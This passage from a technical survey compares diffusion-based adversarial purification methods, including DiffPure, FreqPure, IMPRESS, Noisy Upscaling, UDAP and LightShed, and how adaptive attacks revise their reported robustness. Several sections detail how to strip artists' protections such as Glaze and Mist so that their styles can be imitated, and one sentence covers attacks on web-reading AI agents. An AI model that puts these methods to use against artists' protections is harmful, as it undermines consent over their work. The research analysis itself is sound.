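Here ξ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one, and ᾱ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as *t* grows. The noise masks the perturbation along with some of the picture's fine detail. The diffusion model was trained on clean images, so it tends to replace both with detail that a clean image might have.

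DiffPure's main setting is the step at which it stops adding noise. The procedure does not measure or limit how far the purified image moves from the input.

In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) report how the noise level affects DiffPure on ImageNet. They express the noise level as a share of the full diffusion process and use perturbations with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

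| Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74.0% | 40.6% |
| 30% | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 40% | 61.7% | 41.7% |

Going from 20% to 30% removes more of the perturbation and lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point. At 40%, the purifier destroys so much of the image that both figures fall.

### Guidance towards the input

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, add a pull towards the perturbed image while the diffusion model removes the noise. In an ordinary denoising step, the model draws a slightly less noisy image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. The guided version shifts the mean:

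$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu - s_t \Sigma \nabla_{x_t} d(x_t, x'_t),\; \Sigma\big)$$

The partly denoised image *x*_t still contains noise, so the method compares it with *x′*_t, the perturbed image at the same noise level. The distance *d* is either the mean squared error or the negative of SSIM. Its gradient points in the direction that increases *d*, so subtracting it moves the result closer to the input. Guidance does this at every distance and sets no limit, unlike the penalties in LPA and Glaze, which are zero within the budget.

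The strength of the pull is

$$s_t = a \cdot \frac{3\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}{\gamma \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where γ is the L-infinity budget the defender expects and *a* is a constant tuned by hand. The fraction compares the size of the noise with the size of the perturbation. While there is a lot of noise, the noisy input reveals little of the perturbation, so a strong pull towards it is fairly safe. Near the end the perturbation is exposed and the pull has to be weak. In the main CIFAR-10 test, *s*_t is about 13 times as large in the first denoising step as in the last.

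That test used 36 steps of noise, which randomly changed each colour value with a standard deviation of about 16 levels, and repeated the procedure four times. The perturbations had a budget of 8/255, and the attacker did not take the purifier into account.

| Guidance | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 88.74% |
| Mean squared error | 93.5% | 90.06% |
| SSIM | 93.5% | 90.10% |

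Only the guidance changes in this comparison. Guidance adds about 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing SSIM over squared error changes accuracy by about 0.04 points. Guidance matters more when the purifier adds more noise. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell less with guidance as the number of steps grew.

The small gain may not hold under an adaptive attack. Pei and colleagues list robust accuracies of 81.5% for DiffPure and 75.6% for the guided method under BPDA+EOT, which approximates the purifier's gradient and averages over its random noise. The two purifiers also differ in other settings, so these figures don't show that guidance does harm, but they don't suggest that it helps either.

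In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, Wu, Ye and Gu (2022) start denoising from pure noise because, they argue, a noisy copy of the perturbed image still carries corrupted structure. The perturbed image therefore affects the result only through the guidance. They chose squared error for the guidance because a neural network that compares image features would itself be open to attack, a weakness that attacks on LPIPS exploit.

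In their tests, robust accuracy was 79.5% without guidance, 83.7% with it, and 91.9% with guidance and a pure-noise start. But the perturbations had an L2 norm of only 8/255, which changes each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.14 levels if spread evenly. The differences in accuracy therefore probably reflect how much of the picture each version preserves more than how much of the perturbation it removes.

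### L1 guidance

In *MimicDiffusion*, Song and Lai (2023) point out a flaw in guidance by squared error. The gradient is twice the difference between the current image and the perturbed one, so the perturbation affects every guidance step.

Suppose a colour value is 100 in the clean image and 108 in the perturbed one, and the purifier's current estimate is 130. The gradient of the squared error is 60 if the target is the clean image and 44 if it is the perturbed image. The gradient of the L1 norm depends only on the sign of the difference, so the perturbed image gives the same gradient, +1, as the clean image, which the purifier doesn't have.

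This works as long as the estimate is further from the clean value than the perturbed value is. If the estimate is 104, it has to decrease to approach the clean value but increase to approach the perturbed one. To handle such cases, Song and Lai add a second L1 term that compares the images after a super-resolution operation, which they expect to enlarge the differences. This is doubtful because the operation they describe uses bicubic interpolation, which computes weighted sums of neighbouring values and doesn't necessarily enlarge every difference.

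The choice of norm had a large effect in their CIFAR-10 test. With both guidance terms, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 57.1% with L2 and 89.1% with L1, while clean accuracy was about 91% in both cases. Applying the guidance only in the middle of the denoising raised the L1 figure to 92.6%.

The real gap may be narrower for two reasons. L1 guidance uses the sign function, which is flat almost everywhere, so an attacker who computes gradients through the purifier may get little useful information from it. AutoAttack can also be too weak against purifiers that use random noise. Pei and colleagues list another guided purifier that kept 77.1% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 49.2% under PGD.

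### Keeping the low frequencies

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as the gradual change from sky to ground, and high frequencies are fine ones. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Pei and colleagues compared clean and perturbed images and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase grew with frequency. DiffPure's noise, by contrast, disrupts all frequencies.

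Their method, FreqPure, therefore keeps the low frequencies of the input. At each denoising step it

1. estimates the finished image from the current noisy one
2. replaces the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with those of the perturbed image
3. moves each low-frequency phase to within a fixed range of the phase in the perturbed image
4. converts the result back to pixels and continues denoising.

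Suppose a low-frequency wave has amplitude 50 and phase 1.0 in the perturbed image, but amplitude 46 and phase 1.3 in the estimate. If the phase may differ from the perturbed image's by at most 0.2, the corrected wave has amplitude 50 and phase 1.2. FreqPure copies the amplitude because perturbations hardly affect it at low frequencies. It allows the phase to vary somewhat because perturbations disturb the phase at every frequency. It does not constrain high frequencies.

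Pei and colleagues tested the two corrections separately on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Correction | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 71.7% |
| Amplitude only | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Phase only | 91.4% | 76.2% |
| Both | 92.2% | 77.4% |

Keeping the input's low-frequency amplitudes improves robustness by nearly six points, or about 30 of the 512 test images, and adding the phase correction restores clean accuracy. FreqPure's lead over DiffPure was much smaller against PGD, the stronger attack, with 59.4% accuracy compared with 56.8%.

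### IMPRESS

Purification before classification only has to preserve enough content for the classifier to label the image correctly, but someone who purifies a protected picture to imitate the artist also wants to keep the brushwork and colours.

When Stable Diffusion encodes an ordinary painting and decodes it again, the painting comes back nearly unchanged. A painting protected with Glaze comes back looking visibly different, closer to the style Glaze aimed for. Cao and colleagues built IMPRESS on this difference. It searches for an image that survives the round trip and still resembles the perturbed picture:

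$$\min_{x_{\text{pur}}} \; \|x_{\text{pur}} - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{pur}}))\|_2^2 \; + \; \alpha \max(\text{LPIPS}(x_{\text{pur}}, x') - p,\; 0)$$

𝓔 and 𝓓 are the generator's encoder and decoder. The second term is a soft LPIPS bound like the one in Glaze's objective, with budget *p* and weight α. Without it, the search could return any image that the encoder and decoder reproduce well, even one that retains little of the painting.

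Cao and colleagues set *p* to 0.1, twice the budget they used for Glaze. When they varied it, a budget that was too small left some of the protective perturbation in place, and one that was too large let the purifier damage the style.

IMPRESS was tested on eight historical painters, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on 24 works by each. Two classifiers then sorted the generated pictures into art genres. An imitation counted as successful if the painter's genre was among the classifier's top three predictions.

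| Training pictures | CLIP classifier | Diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Protected with Glaze | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Protected, then purified with IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

Simpler processing recovered less. The diffusion classifier's score was 68.0% after the protected pictures were shrunk to half size and enlarged again, and 67.6% after JPEG compression.

IMPRESS had no such advantage on photographs protected with PhotoGuard. Edits of the purified photographs had an SSIM of 0.49 with edits of the clean ones, compared with 0.52 after JPEG compression and 0.41 with no purification.

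Cao and colleagues also tried to make Glaze resist IMPRESS by adding the round-trip error to Glaze's objective, so that a protected picture would change little when encoded and decoded. With the best weight on this term, IMPRESS still restored style accuracy to 81.9%. The protection failed even without purification when the weight was very large, with accuracy at 77.1%.

### The bound on total drift

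Cao and colleagues reason that because the perturbed image is close to the clean one, a purified image close to the perturbed one must also be close to the clean one. This is only partly true, because the changes from perturbation and purification can add up, leaving the purified image farther from the clean one than the perturbed image was.

If the owner and the purifier have equal budgets, the total distance can reach twice the budget in L-infinity (16/255 for two budgets of 8/255) and four times the budget in squared LPIPS. The factor is four because only the square root of the squared LPIPS score obeys the triangle inequality. With two budgets of 0.07, the square root of the total distance is at most √0.07 + √0.07 ≈ 0.529, so the total distance is at most 0.28.

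The purified image's final distance from the original depends on the direction in which the purifier moves it. Suppose the owner's change and the purifier's change each have an LPIPS distance of exactly 0.07, and treat the activations as points in ordinary space. If the purifier exactly reverses the owner's change, the final distance is 0. If it moves at right angles to that change, the distance is 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. The distance reaches the limit of 0.28 only if the purifier continues in the same direction.

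For the budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 in the IMPRESS experiments, the limit is (√0.05 + √0.1)² ≈ 0.29. This isn't guaranteed, because both bounds are soft, so either picture may exceed its budget. The purifier still seems to have moved in a useful direction, since the encodings of the purified paintings came steadily closer to those of the clean ones.

The purifier also needs a budget at least as large as the owner's, or the clean image may fall outside the range of changes it can make. An imitator who doesn't know the owner's budget has to guess it.

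### The reply from Glaze's developers

Shan and colleagues ran the IMPRESS code on pictures protected with Glaze's default budget of 0.07 and raised four objections.

- **Contemporary artists:** Image generators already know the styles of painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. For two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, a generator trained on purified pictures produced many visible flaws.
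- **Smooth styles:** Results were also poor for Ivan Shishkin and Ivan Aivazovsky, two historical painters with smooth surfaces. Shan and colleagues suggest that the purifier would have to recover such a surface very precisely.
- **Blur:** Purifying unprotected paintings removed texture and left them blurry.
- **The CLIP metric:** A very poor cubist picture still counts as cubism, so genre accuracy says little about whether an imitation is good enough to use.

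The last objection is the most damaging to the 87.0% figure. It also weakens Cao and colleagues' evidence that IMPRESS leaves clean pictures unharmed. That evidence is a score of 91.2% for a generator trained on purified clean paintings, but the same CLIP classifier produced the score and might not detect the blur.

Shan and colleagues, who have a stake in Glaze, support the other three objections with example pictures they chose, and they don't count how often the flaws occur. They also don't report the LPIPS distances of the blurred paintings, so it is unclear whether the blur fitted within the budget of 0.1 or the soft bound let the purifier exceed it.

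### IMPRESS++ and Noisy Upscaling

Hönig and colleagues accepted the criticism of automatic metrics and used human judges. As in their test without purifiers, they counted how often people preferred the imitation to one from a generator trained on unprotected art. Purification that completely undid the protection would therefore score about 50%.

One of the purifiers they tested, IMPRESS++, is a modified IMPRESS. It replaces the soft LPIPS bound with a hard L-infinity bound of 8/255, enforced by PGD. But it also

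- adds Gaussian noise to the pictures first
- steers the generator away from the style of the protected pictures, a technique called negative prompting
- cleans the generated pictures with DiffPure afterwards.

Because all of these changed at once, a difference in results between IMPRESS and IMPRESS++ could not show whether LPIPS or L-infinity is the better constraint. The constraint itself changed in two ways, since IMPRESS++ uses a different distance and replaces a soft bound with a hard one. A purifier limited to an L-infinity distance of 8/255 could in principle undo the changes made by Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which had the same limit, but some of Glaze's changes may be too large for it to reverse.

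Noisy Upscaling preserves the content of the protected picture by using the picture to guide an upscaler, a diffusion model that increases resolution. It sets no limit on the distance between the output and the input. The method adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then upscales it. Either step alone roughly preserves the perturbation, but together they remove it. The upscaler was trained on noisy pictures and takes the noise level as an input, so it removes the perturbation along with the added noise.

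In the table, each cell gives the score for quality and then for style.

| Purifier | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2%, 30.8% | 9.0%, 19.4% | 11.6%, 21.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.6%, 35.4% | 21.0%, 35.4% | 20.6%, 31.2% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4%, 27.8% | 37.4%, 31.6% | 32.2%, 28.6% |
| DiffPure | 32.0%, 37.6% | 35.8%, 37.4% | 26.6%, 31.0% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4%, 41.6% | 42.8%, 44.2% | 45.0%, 44.0% |

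Noisy Upscaling did best in every column, although nothing in it limits the distance from the input. IMPRESS++ improved quality but did worse on style than plain Gaussian noise, and against Glaze it did worse on style than no purification. Good purification evidently doesn't require an explicit budget. The study doesn't show that budgets are harmful, because the four purifiers differ in many other ways.

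IMPRESS++ averaged 26.8% on quality against Glaze for the five contemporary artists and 44.0% for the five historical ones, which fits the complaint about IMPRESS and living artists. However, the gap was almost as large before purification (14.4% and 30.0%), so the purifier didn't create most of it. Across all three tools, Noisy Upscaling scored 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

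Noisy Upscaling doesn't seem to blur pictures noticeably either. In a comparison of only twelve artworks, people preferred the quality of the processed version to the original exactly half the time.

Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study.

### UDAP and LightShed

*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents UDAP, a purifier that extends IMPRESS's reconstruction idea to the diffusion process. UDAP uses DDIM inversion, which runs a picture through the diffusion model to a noisy state and back along a nearly reversible path. In the paper's example, the L2 error after this round trip was 0.004 for clean pictures, 0.034 for pictures protected with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.056 for those protected with Mist.

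UDAP adjusts the picture's encoding *z* to reduce the squared error between the reconstruction and the input:

$$\min_z \; \|\mathcal{D}(p(q(z))) - x'\|_2^2$$

Here *q* is the path to the noisy state, *p* is the path back, and 𝓓 decodes the result. The search starts from the encoding of *x′* and stops when the error falls below a threshold. UDAP then decodes *z* to get the purified image.

IMPRESS compares the purified image with its own reconstruction and needs a separate LPIPS term to keep the purified image close to the input. UDAP uses a single squared error between the reconstruction and the input for both purposes. This error penalizes differences but sets no fixed limit on how far the purified image may move from the input. Because the input still contains the perturbation, UDAP also relies on the diffusion model being unable to reproduce the perturbation easily.

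Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned generators on purified face photographs and measured how closely the generated faces matched the real person. When they used clean photographs instead, the similarity was 0.63. PID, Anti-DF and MetaCloak are other protection tools, and GridPure is another diffusion-based purifier.

| Protection | No purifier | DiffPure | GridPure | UDAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
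| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Anti-DF | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| PID | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MetaCloak | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

UDAP did best against every tool, and its lead was largest against MetaCloak. The comparison leaves out IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling. Like the user study, it tests whole purifiers, so it can't show how much the squared error contributes.

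LightShed (2025) tries to work out the perturbation itself. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes it, a neural network learns to ignore a picture's content and output an estimate of the perturbation, δ̂. LightShed then subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{\text{pur}} = x' - \hat\delta = x + (\delta - \hat\delta)$$

LightShed estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, so the distance between the purified and clean pictures, measured with a norm, equals the size of the error in the estimate. If the true perturbation raises a colour value by 8 levels and the network estimates 6, the purified value is 2 levels too high. LightShed needs no budget, but it depends on perturbations having regular patterns that a network can learn. It accurately reconstructs Glaze and Nightshade perturbations, even in pictures that carry both.

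Anything the network subtracts from an unprotected picture damages it. LightShed therefore first checks the entropy of the estimate, a measure of how varied its values are, and purifies the picture only if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

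## Does a purified image that looks closer to the original mean a stronger defence?

Nie and colleagues described DiffPure as recovering clean images from perturbed ones. In this description, purification reverses an attack. The attacker moves an image a short distance from the clean one, and the purifier moves it back. If this description were right, the distance between the purified and clean images would measure a defence's strength without the heavy computation of running an attack.

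### Distances before and after purification

Liu and Wei (2025) tested this idea on CIFAR-10 in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They perturbed images using PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and measured their distance from the clean images before and after purification. They ran the diffusion model in three ways. DDPM adds random noise at every denoising step. DDIM adds noise only before denoising starts. The reverse-only version skips that initial noise but keeps DDPM's random denoising steps.

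| Version | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Every version of purification left the image further from the clean one by all three measures. With DDPM, the root-mean-square change per colour value grew from about 5 levels to 17, and the largest change grew from 8 levels to about 81. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the L2 distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7.

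The attack itself has little effect on how far the purified image is from the clean one. When Liu and Wei replaced the adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same maximum size, that distance barely changed. They then tried stronger noise.

| Largest random change | L2 before purification | L2 after purification |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| 32/255 | 4.02 | 3.82 |
| 64/255 | 8.03 | 5.26 |
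| 128/255 | 16.05 | 9.31 |

The purifier redraws fine detail, and this alone seems to put the image about 3.6 away from the clean one. Purification therefore brings an image closer to the clean one only if it started further away than that.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mapping how purified classifiers respond to small perturbations. Purification often weakened a perturbation by smoothing its effect into a consistent direction, and less often restored the original response.

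### The opposite result in MANI-Pure

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *MANI-Pure* that purification brings images closer to the originals. Their purifier adds more noise to an image's weaker frequencies, where perturbations tend to concentrate, and then applies FreqPure. The table gives average similarity to the clean CIFAR-10 images with CLIP ViT-L/14 as the classifier. REAP is an earlier diffusion purifier that adds noise gradually.

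| Image | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| Purified with REAP | 0.804 | 0.255 |
| Purified with DiffPure | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| Purified with FreqPure | 0.917 | 0.121 |
| Purified with MANI-Pure | 0.927 | 0.113 |

DiffPure halves the LPIPS distance here, and the two newest purifiers cut it to about a quarter. This is consistent with Liu and Wei, who measured SSIM and norms but not LPIPS. LPIPS distance can be large for noise with a small L2 norm, so replacing that noise with natural-looking detail can lower LPIPS while raising L2.

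The two studies share only one measure, SSIM, and their results differ mostly before purification. The perturbed images start at 0.965 in one study and 0.820 in Huang and colleagues' study. After DiffPure, the values are 0.796 and 0.834, respectively. If Huang and colleagues' perturbed images had started at 0.965, all four purifiers, including MANI-Pure, would have moved them away from the clean images.

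It isn't clear why the starting points differ so much. Both studies use CIFAR-10, and Huang and colleagues use the same 8/255 budget in their main L-infinity tests. However, they don't state the attack, image size or LPIPS backbone behind their similarity scores. CLIP takes 224×224-pixel images, so they may have enlarged the 32×32 photographs before perturbing or comparing them, and SSIM scores can change with image size.

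Another result from Huang and colleagues fits Liu and Wei's account. When the attack targeted a different CLIP classifier, the perturbed images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.391 instead of 0.440. After DiffPure, the distance was 0.211 in both cases. The purifier seems to determine the final distance from the clean image, almost regardless of the perturbation.

### Compression

If purification doesn't restore the original image, it must help in some other way. Liu and Wei propose that it compresses the space around each image. They compare the purified adversarial image with a purified copy of the clean image, using the same random noise for both.

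Suppose a colour value is 100 in the clean image and 108 in the perturbed one, and the purifier changes 100 to 112 and 108 to 114. Purification moves the perturbed value further from the original clean value, from 8 levels away to 14. But it also shrinks the difference caused by the attack from 8 levels to 2. If the classifier recognises the purified clean image, it only has to withstand a perturbation a quarter as large.

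Liu and Wei call this ratio the compression rate:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\|f_\xi(x+\delta) - f_\xi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Here *x* is the clean image, δ is the perturbation, and *f*_ξ is the purifier with its random noise fixed at ξ. In the example, the rate is 2/8, or 0.25. On CIFAR-10, a cloud of slightly altered copies of one image shrank from an L2 radius of 1.004 to 0.241 when every copy received the same noise. It grew to 3.282 when each copy received fresh noise. The noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between the copies did.

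Compression predicts robustness where closeness fails. The last column below gives robust accuracy when the attacker knows the noise.

| Version | L2 from the clean image | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 2.810 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| Reverse-only | 3.078 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 3.641 | 0.231 | 23.7% |

DDIM leaves images closest to the originals but provides the weakest defence. This comparison covers only three versions, but the pattern also held when Liu and Wei varied the amount of noise. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 150 lowered DDPM's compression rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised its robust accuracy from 0.1% to 35.3%.

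They also used FID to test whether purification works by making perturbed images, as a group, resemble clean ones. For the reverse-only version, FID worsened from 0.150 at 20 steps to 0.201 at 150 steps, while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

Liu and Wei used the compression rate to estimate robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. They measured how large a perturbation the classifier alone could withstand on each purified clean image. They then counted the images on which it could withstand the attack budget shrunk by the compression rate, which for DDPM reduces 8 levels to about 1.8. The estimates were 26.0% for DDPM, 40.9% for the reverse-only version and 10.6% for DDIM. These are close to the measured figures but somewhat too high for the two more robust versions.

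The compression comes mainly from the denoising steps, which pull an image towards ones the diffusion model considers likely. Liu and Wei illustrate this with a simple model in which images follow a Gaussian distribution. Along a direction in which images have variance σ², a step of size *h* multiplies any deviation by

$$1 - \frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

With *h* = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 for a variance of 1 and 0.5 for a variance of 0.2. Ten steps leave 35% of a deviation in the first direction and 0.1% in the second. This kind of purifier removes changes that are rare in natural images and preserves those that resemble natural variation.

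A perceptually guided attack can get past a purifier that removes pixel noise well. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure against an attack from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) that makes broad, low-frequency changes guided by LPIPS instead of a norm budget, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.0%. This figure isn't comparable with results at 8/255, because the attack isn't limited to the same changes.

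Blur, occlusion and distortion cause similar problems. In *NAPPure*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that standard purification averaged 43.2% robust accuracy against these three changes on traffic-sign photographs. Their method reached 70.8% by estimating the change together with the clean image, but it requires the type of change to be known in advance.

### How noise and poor gradients weaken an attack

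Most published robust accuracies for diffusion purifiers are much higher than the fixed-noise figures. Liu and Wei measured a robust accuracy of 71.9% for DDPM under PGD when the attacker didn't know the noise. It fell to 59.3% when the attacker averaged the gradient over 15 random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and to 23.7% when the attacker knew the noise.

A perturbation designed for one draw of noise is poorly suited to another. The cosine similarity between perturbations for two different draws averaged 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. With EOT, the perturbation's similarity to the best one for the actual draw rose only to 0.17.

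Many evaluations also approximated the gradient to save memory. BPDA, for example, computes the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains that this approximation works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change an image. It fails for diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially. A purifier can therefore look robust under BPDA partly because it changes images so much.

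Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, avoided the memory problem by recomputing each step when they needed its gradient. DiffPure kept 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA but only 41.8% under PGD with exact gradients. Accuracy with an older type of purifier, based on an energy model, fell from 49.8% to 6.1%.

### The revisions of DiffPure's robust accuracy

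Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. Liu and Wei trace the first large revision to Lee and Kim, who used full gradients in 2023 and estimated 46.84%. *ADBM* (2024) also judged the earlier tests insufficient and reported nearly the same figure. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) then gave the attacker the exact noise that the purifier would use.

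| Evaluation | Purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | DiffPure | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | DiffPure | PGD, full gradients | 46.84% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | DiffPure with DDPM | PGD, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | DiffPure with DDPM | PGD, noise unknown | 47.27% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | DiffPure with DDPM | PGD, noise known | 16.80% |
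| Liu and Wei, 2025 | DiffPure with DDPM | PGD, noise known | 23.7% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | DiffPure | PGD, full gradients | 41.76% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | DiffPure with DDPM | PGD, full gradients | 35.48% |

The fall from about 71% to 46% came from better attacks on a defence whose noise remained secret. The fall to 16.8% came from a change in the threat model, which let the attacker know the noise. Liu and colleagues measured that figure on a version of DiffPure with a smaller network, so it doesn't apply to the original. In their ordinary test, this version scored 47.27% and the original scored 55.96%, so the original might also score above 16.8% if the attacker knew its noise.

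Their ordinary test was also fairly short, with 20 PGD steps and 10 draws of noise per step. Using 200 steps and 20 draws lowered the original's score to 48.93% and the smaller version's to 41.02%.

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew only part of the noise. Robust accuracy was 45.41% when the attacker knew the noise added before denoising and 35.25% when the attacker knew the noise added during denoising. Most of the protection disappeared only when the attacker knew both, which lowered robust accuracy to 16.80%.

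Evaluations can also make a purifier look too weak. The paper introducing DiffAttack reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under that attack. Du and colleagues ran the attack again, purified each perturbed image 50 times and classified it from the average output, and got 61.57%. They warn that counting an attack as successful after a single unlucky purification exaggerates the attack's strength.

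### Should the attacker know the noise?

Liu and colleagues argue that the noise, like the image, is an input to the purifier, so an attacker who knows everything except the noise lacks complete knowledge. An attacker could obtain the noise by learning the random number generator's seed, the starting value that determines all its output.

The better argument for revealing the noise to the attacker is that it shows how much accuracy comes from the purifier and classifier and how much from hiding the noise. With the noise revealed, Liu and Wei's DDPM version keeps 23.7 of its 71.9 percentage points, so the other 48.2 depend on the attacker not knowing the noise.

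A defender can easily draw new noise for each image and keep it secret. This secrecy may protect the classifier in ways beyond confusing the attacker's gradients. Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew 128 possible sets of noise and looked for one perturbation that worked against all of them. That perturbation raised the classifier's loss much less than one made for a single known set, which suggests that no perturbation works well against every draw. But they used only one gradient step on 128 images, so a longer attack might succeed more often.

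Du and colleagues' results also suggest that noise gives some real protection. They averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications, which makes the defence almost deterministic, and attacked that average. DiffPure still kept about 42% accuracy. The attack estimated the average from only 20 draws per step, so more draws might lower that accuracy.

However, secret noise helps less if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* both criticise evaluations that purify each image only once. If a perturbed image fools the classifier on 20% of noise draws, it will usually be classified correctly in a single test. Over ten submissions, the chance that it fools the classifier at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Averaging over many purifications largely removes this risk, but 50 purifications take about 50 times as much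 computation as one.

A fixed-noise test therefore fairly measures what purification achieves without secrecy. But 16.8% is too pessimistic an estimate of the risk to a system that uses fresh, secret noise and allows only one attempt.

### Faithful purifiers under attack

In Huang and colleagues' tests, the purifiers that left images closest to the originals also had the highest robust accuracy. The next table compares the purifiers using two classifiers, CLIP ViT-L/14 and WRN-28-10, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. The LPIPS distances come from the CLIP experiment, and the PGD attack has a budget of 8/255.

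| Purifier | LPIPS | CLIP, clean | CLIP, PGD | WRN, clean | WRN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAP | 0.255 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| DiffPure | 0.211 | 86.5% | 85.6% | 90.1% | 56.8% |
| FreqPure | 0.121 | 91.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 59.4% |
| MANI-Pure | 0.113 | 94.1% | 91.0% | 92.6% | 61.3% |

With CLIP, MANI-Pure is more accurate than DiffPure because it damages the images less. Its accuracy is 7.6 points higher on clean images but only 5.5 points higher under attack, so it loses more accuracy to the attack than DiffPure does.

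The attack also seems to have been weak against the purified CLIP models. It lowered DiffPure's accuracy by only one point with CLIP but by 33 points with WRN-28-10. With WRN-28-10, MANI-Pure is more accurate than DiffPure by 2.5 points on clean images and 4.5 points under attack, so it may be slightly more resistant as well as more faithful. But Huang and colleagues used 512 images and ten PGD steps, while Du and colleagues used 100 steps in their CIFAR-10 tests.

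Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing two ways of training a DDPM purifier to restore perturbed images. Training on perturbations chosen to increase the restored image's squared pixel error didn't improve robust accuracy, which went from 47.3% to 47.0%, though clean accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.9%. Training on perturbations chosen to mislead a classifier raised robust accuracy to 51.5% and left clean accuracy at about 86%, even though it made the diffusion model slightly worse at generating images, with FID rising from 3.2 to 5.2.

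Simple processing can preserve images well and still fail against an attacker who expects it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on clean pages by only 3.0 percentage points, and adding Gaussian noise lowered it by 3.4. Against an attacker who didn't know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG and 39.6% with noise. An adaptive attack on 60 pages reduced these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

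A purified image that looks closer to the original does not necessarily mean a stronger defence. In Liu and Wei's experiment, the unpurified perturbed images had an SSIM of about 0.965, higher than any purified images in their study or Huang and colleagues'. Judged by SSIM alone, doing nothing would therefore be the best defence, yet an undefended classifier gets almost none of such images right. LPIPS and SSIM measure fidelity, which matters for keeping the picture's content, but testing resistance to an adaptive attack requires running such an attack.

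## What can be compared in a robustness evaluation?

Two robust accuracies are directly comparable only if the attacks used to measure them had the same budget and searched it about equally well. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet with norm budgets. Anyone who has the clean and perturbed images can check an L-infinity distance exactly, and evaluators share standard attacks for the common norms. But perturbations with equal norms can look very different. Perceptual budgets are meant to make perturbations equally visible, but they require more choices to set and are harder for attacks to search.

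### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and needs only the classifier's outputs. Users have no settings to tune, so they are less likely to weaken the test by accident.

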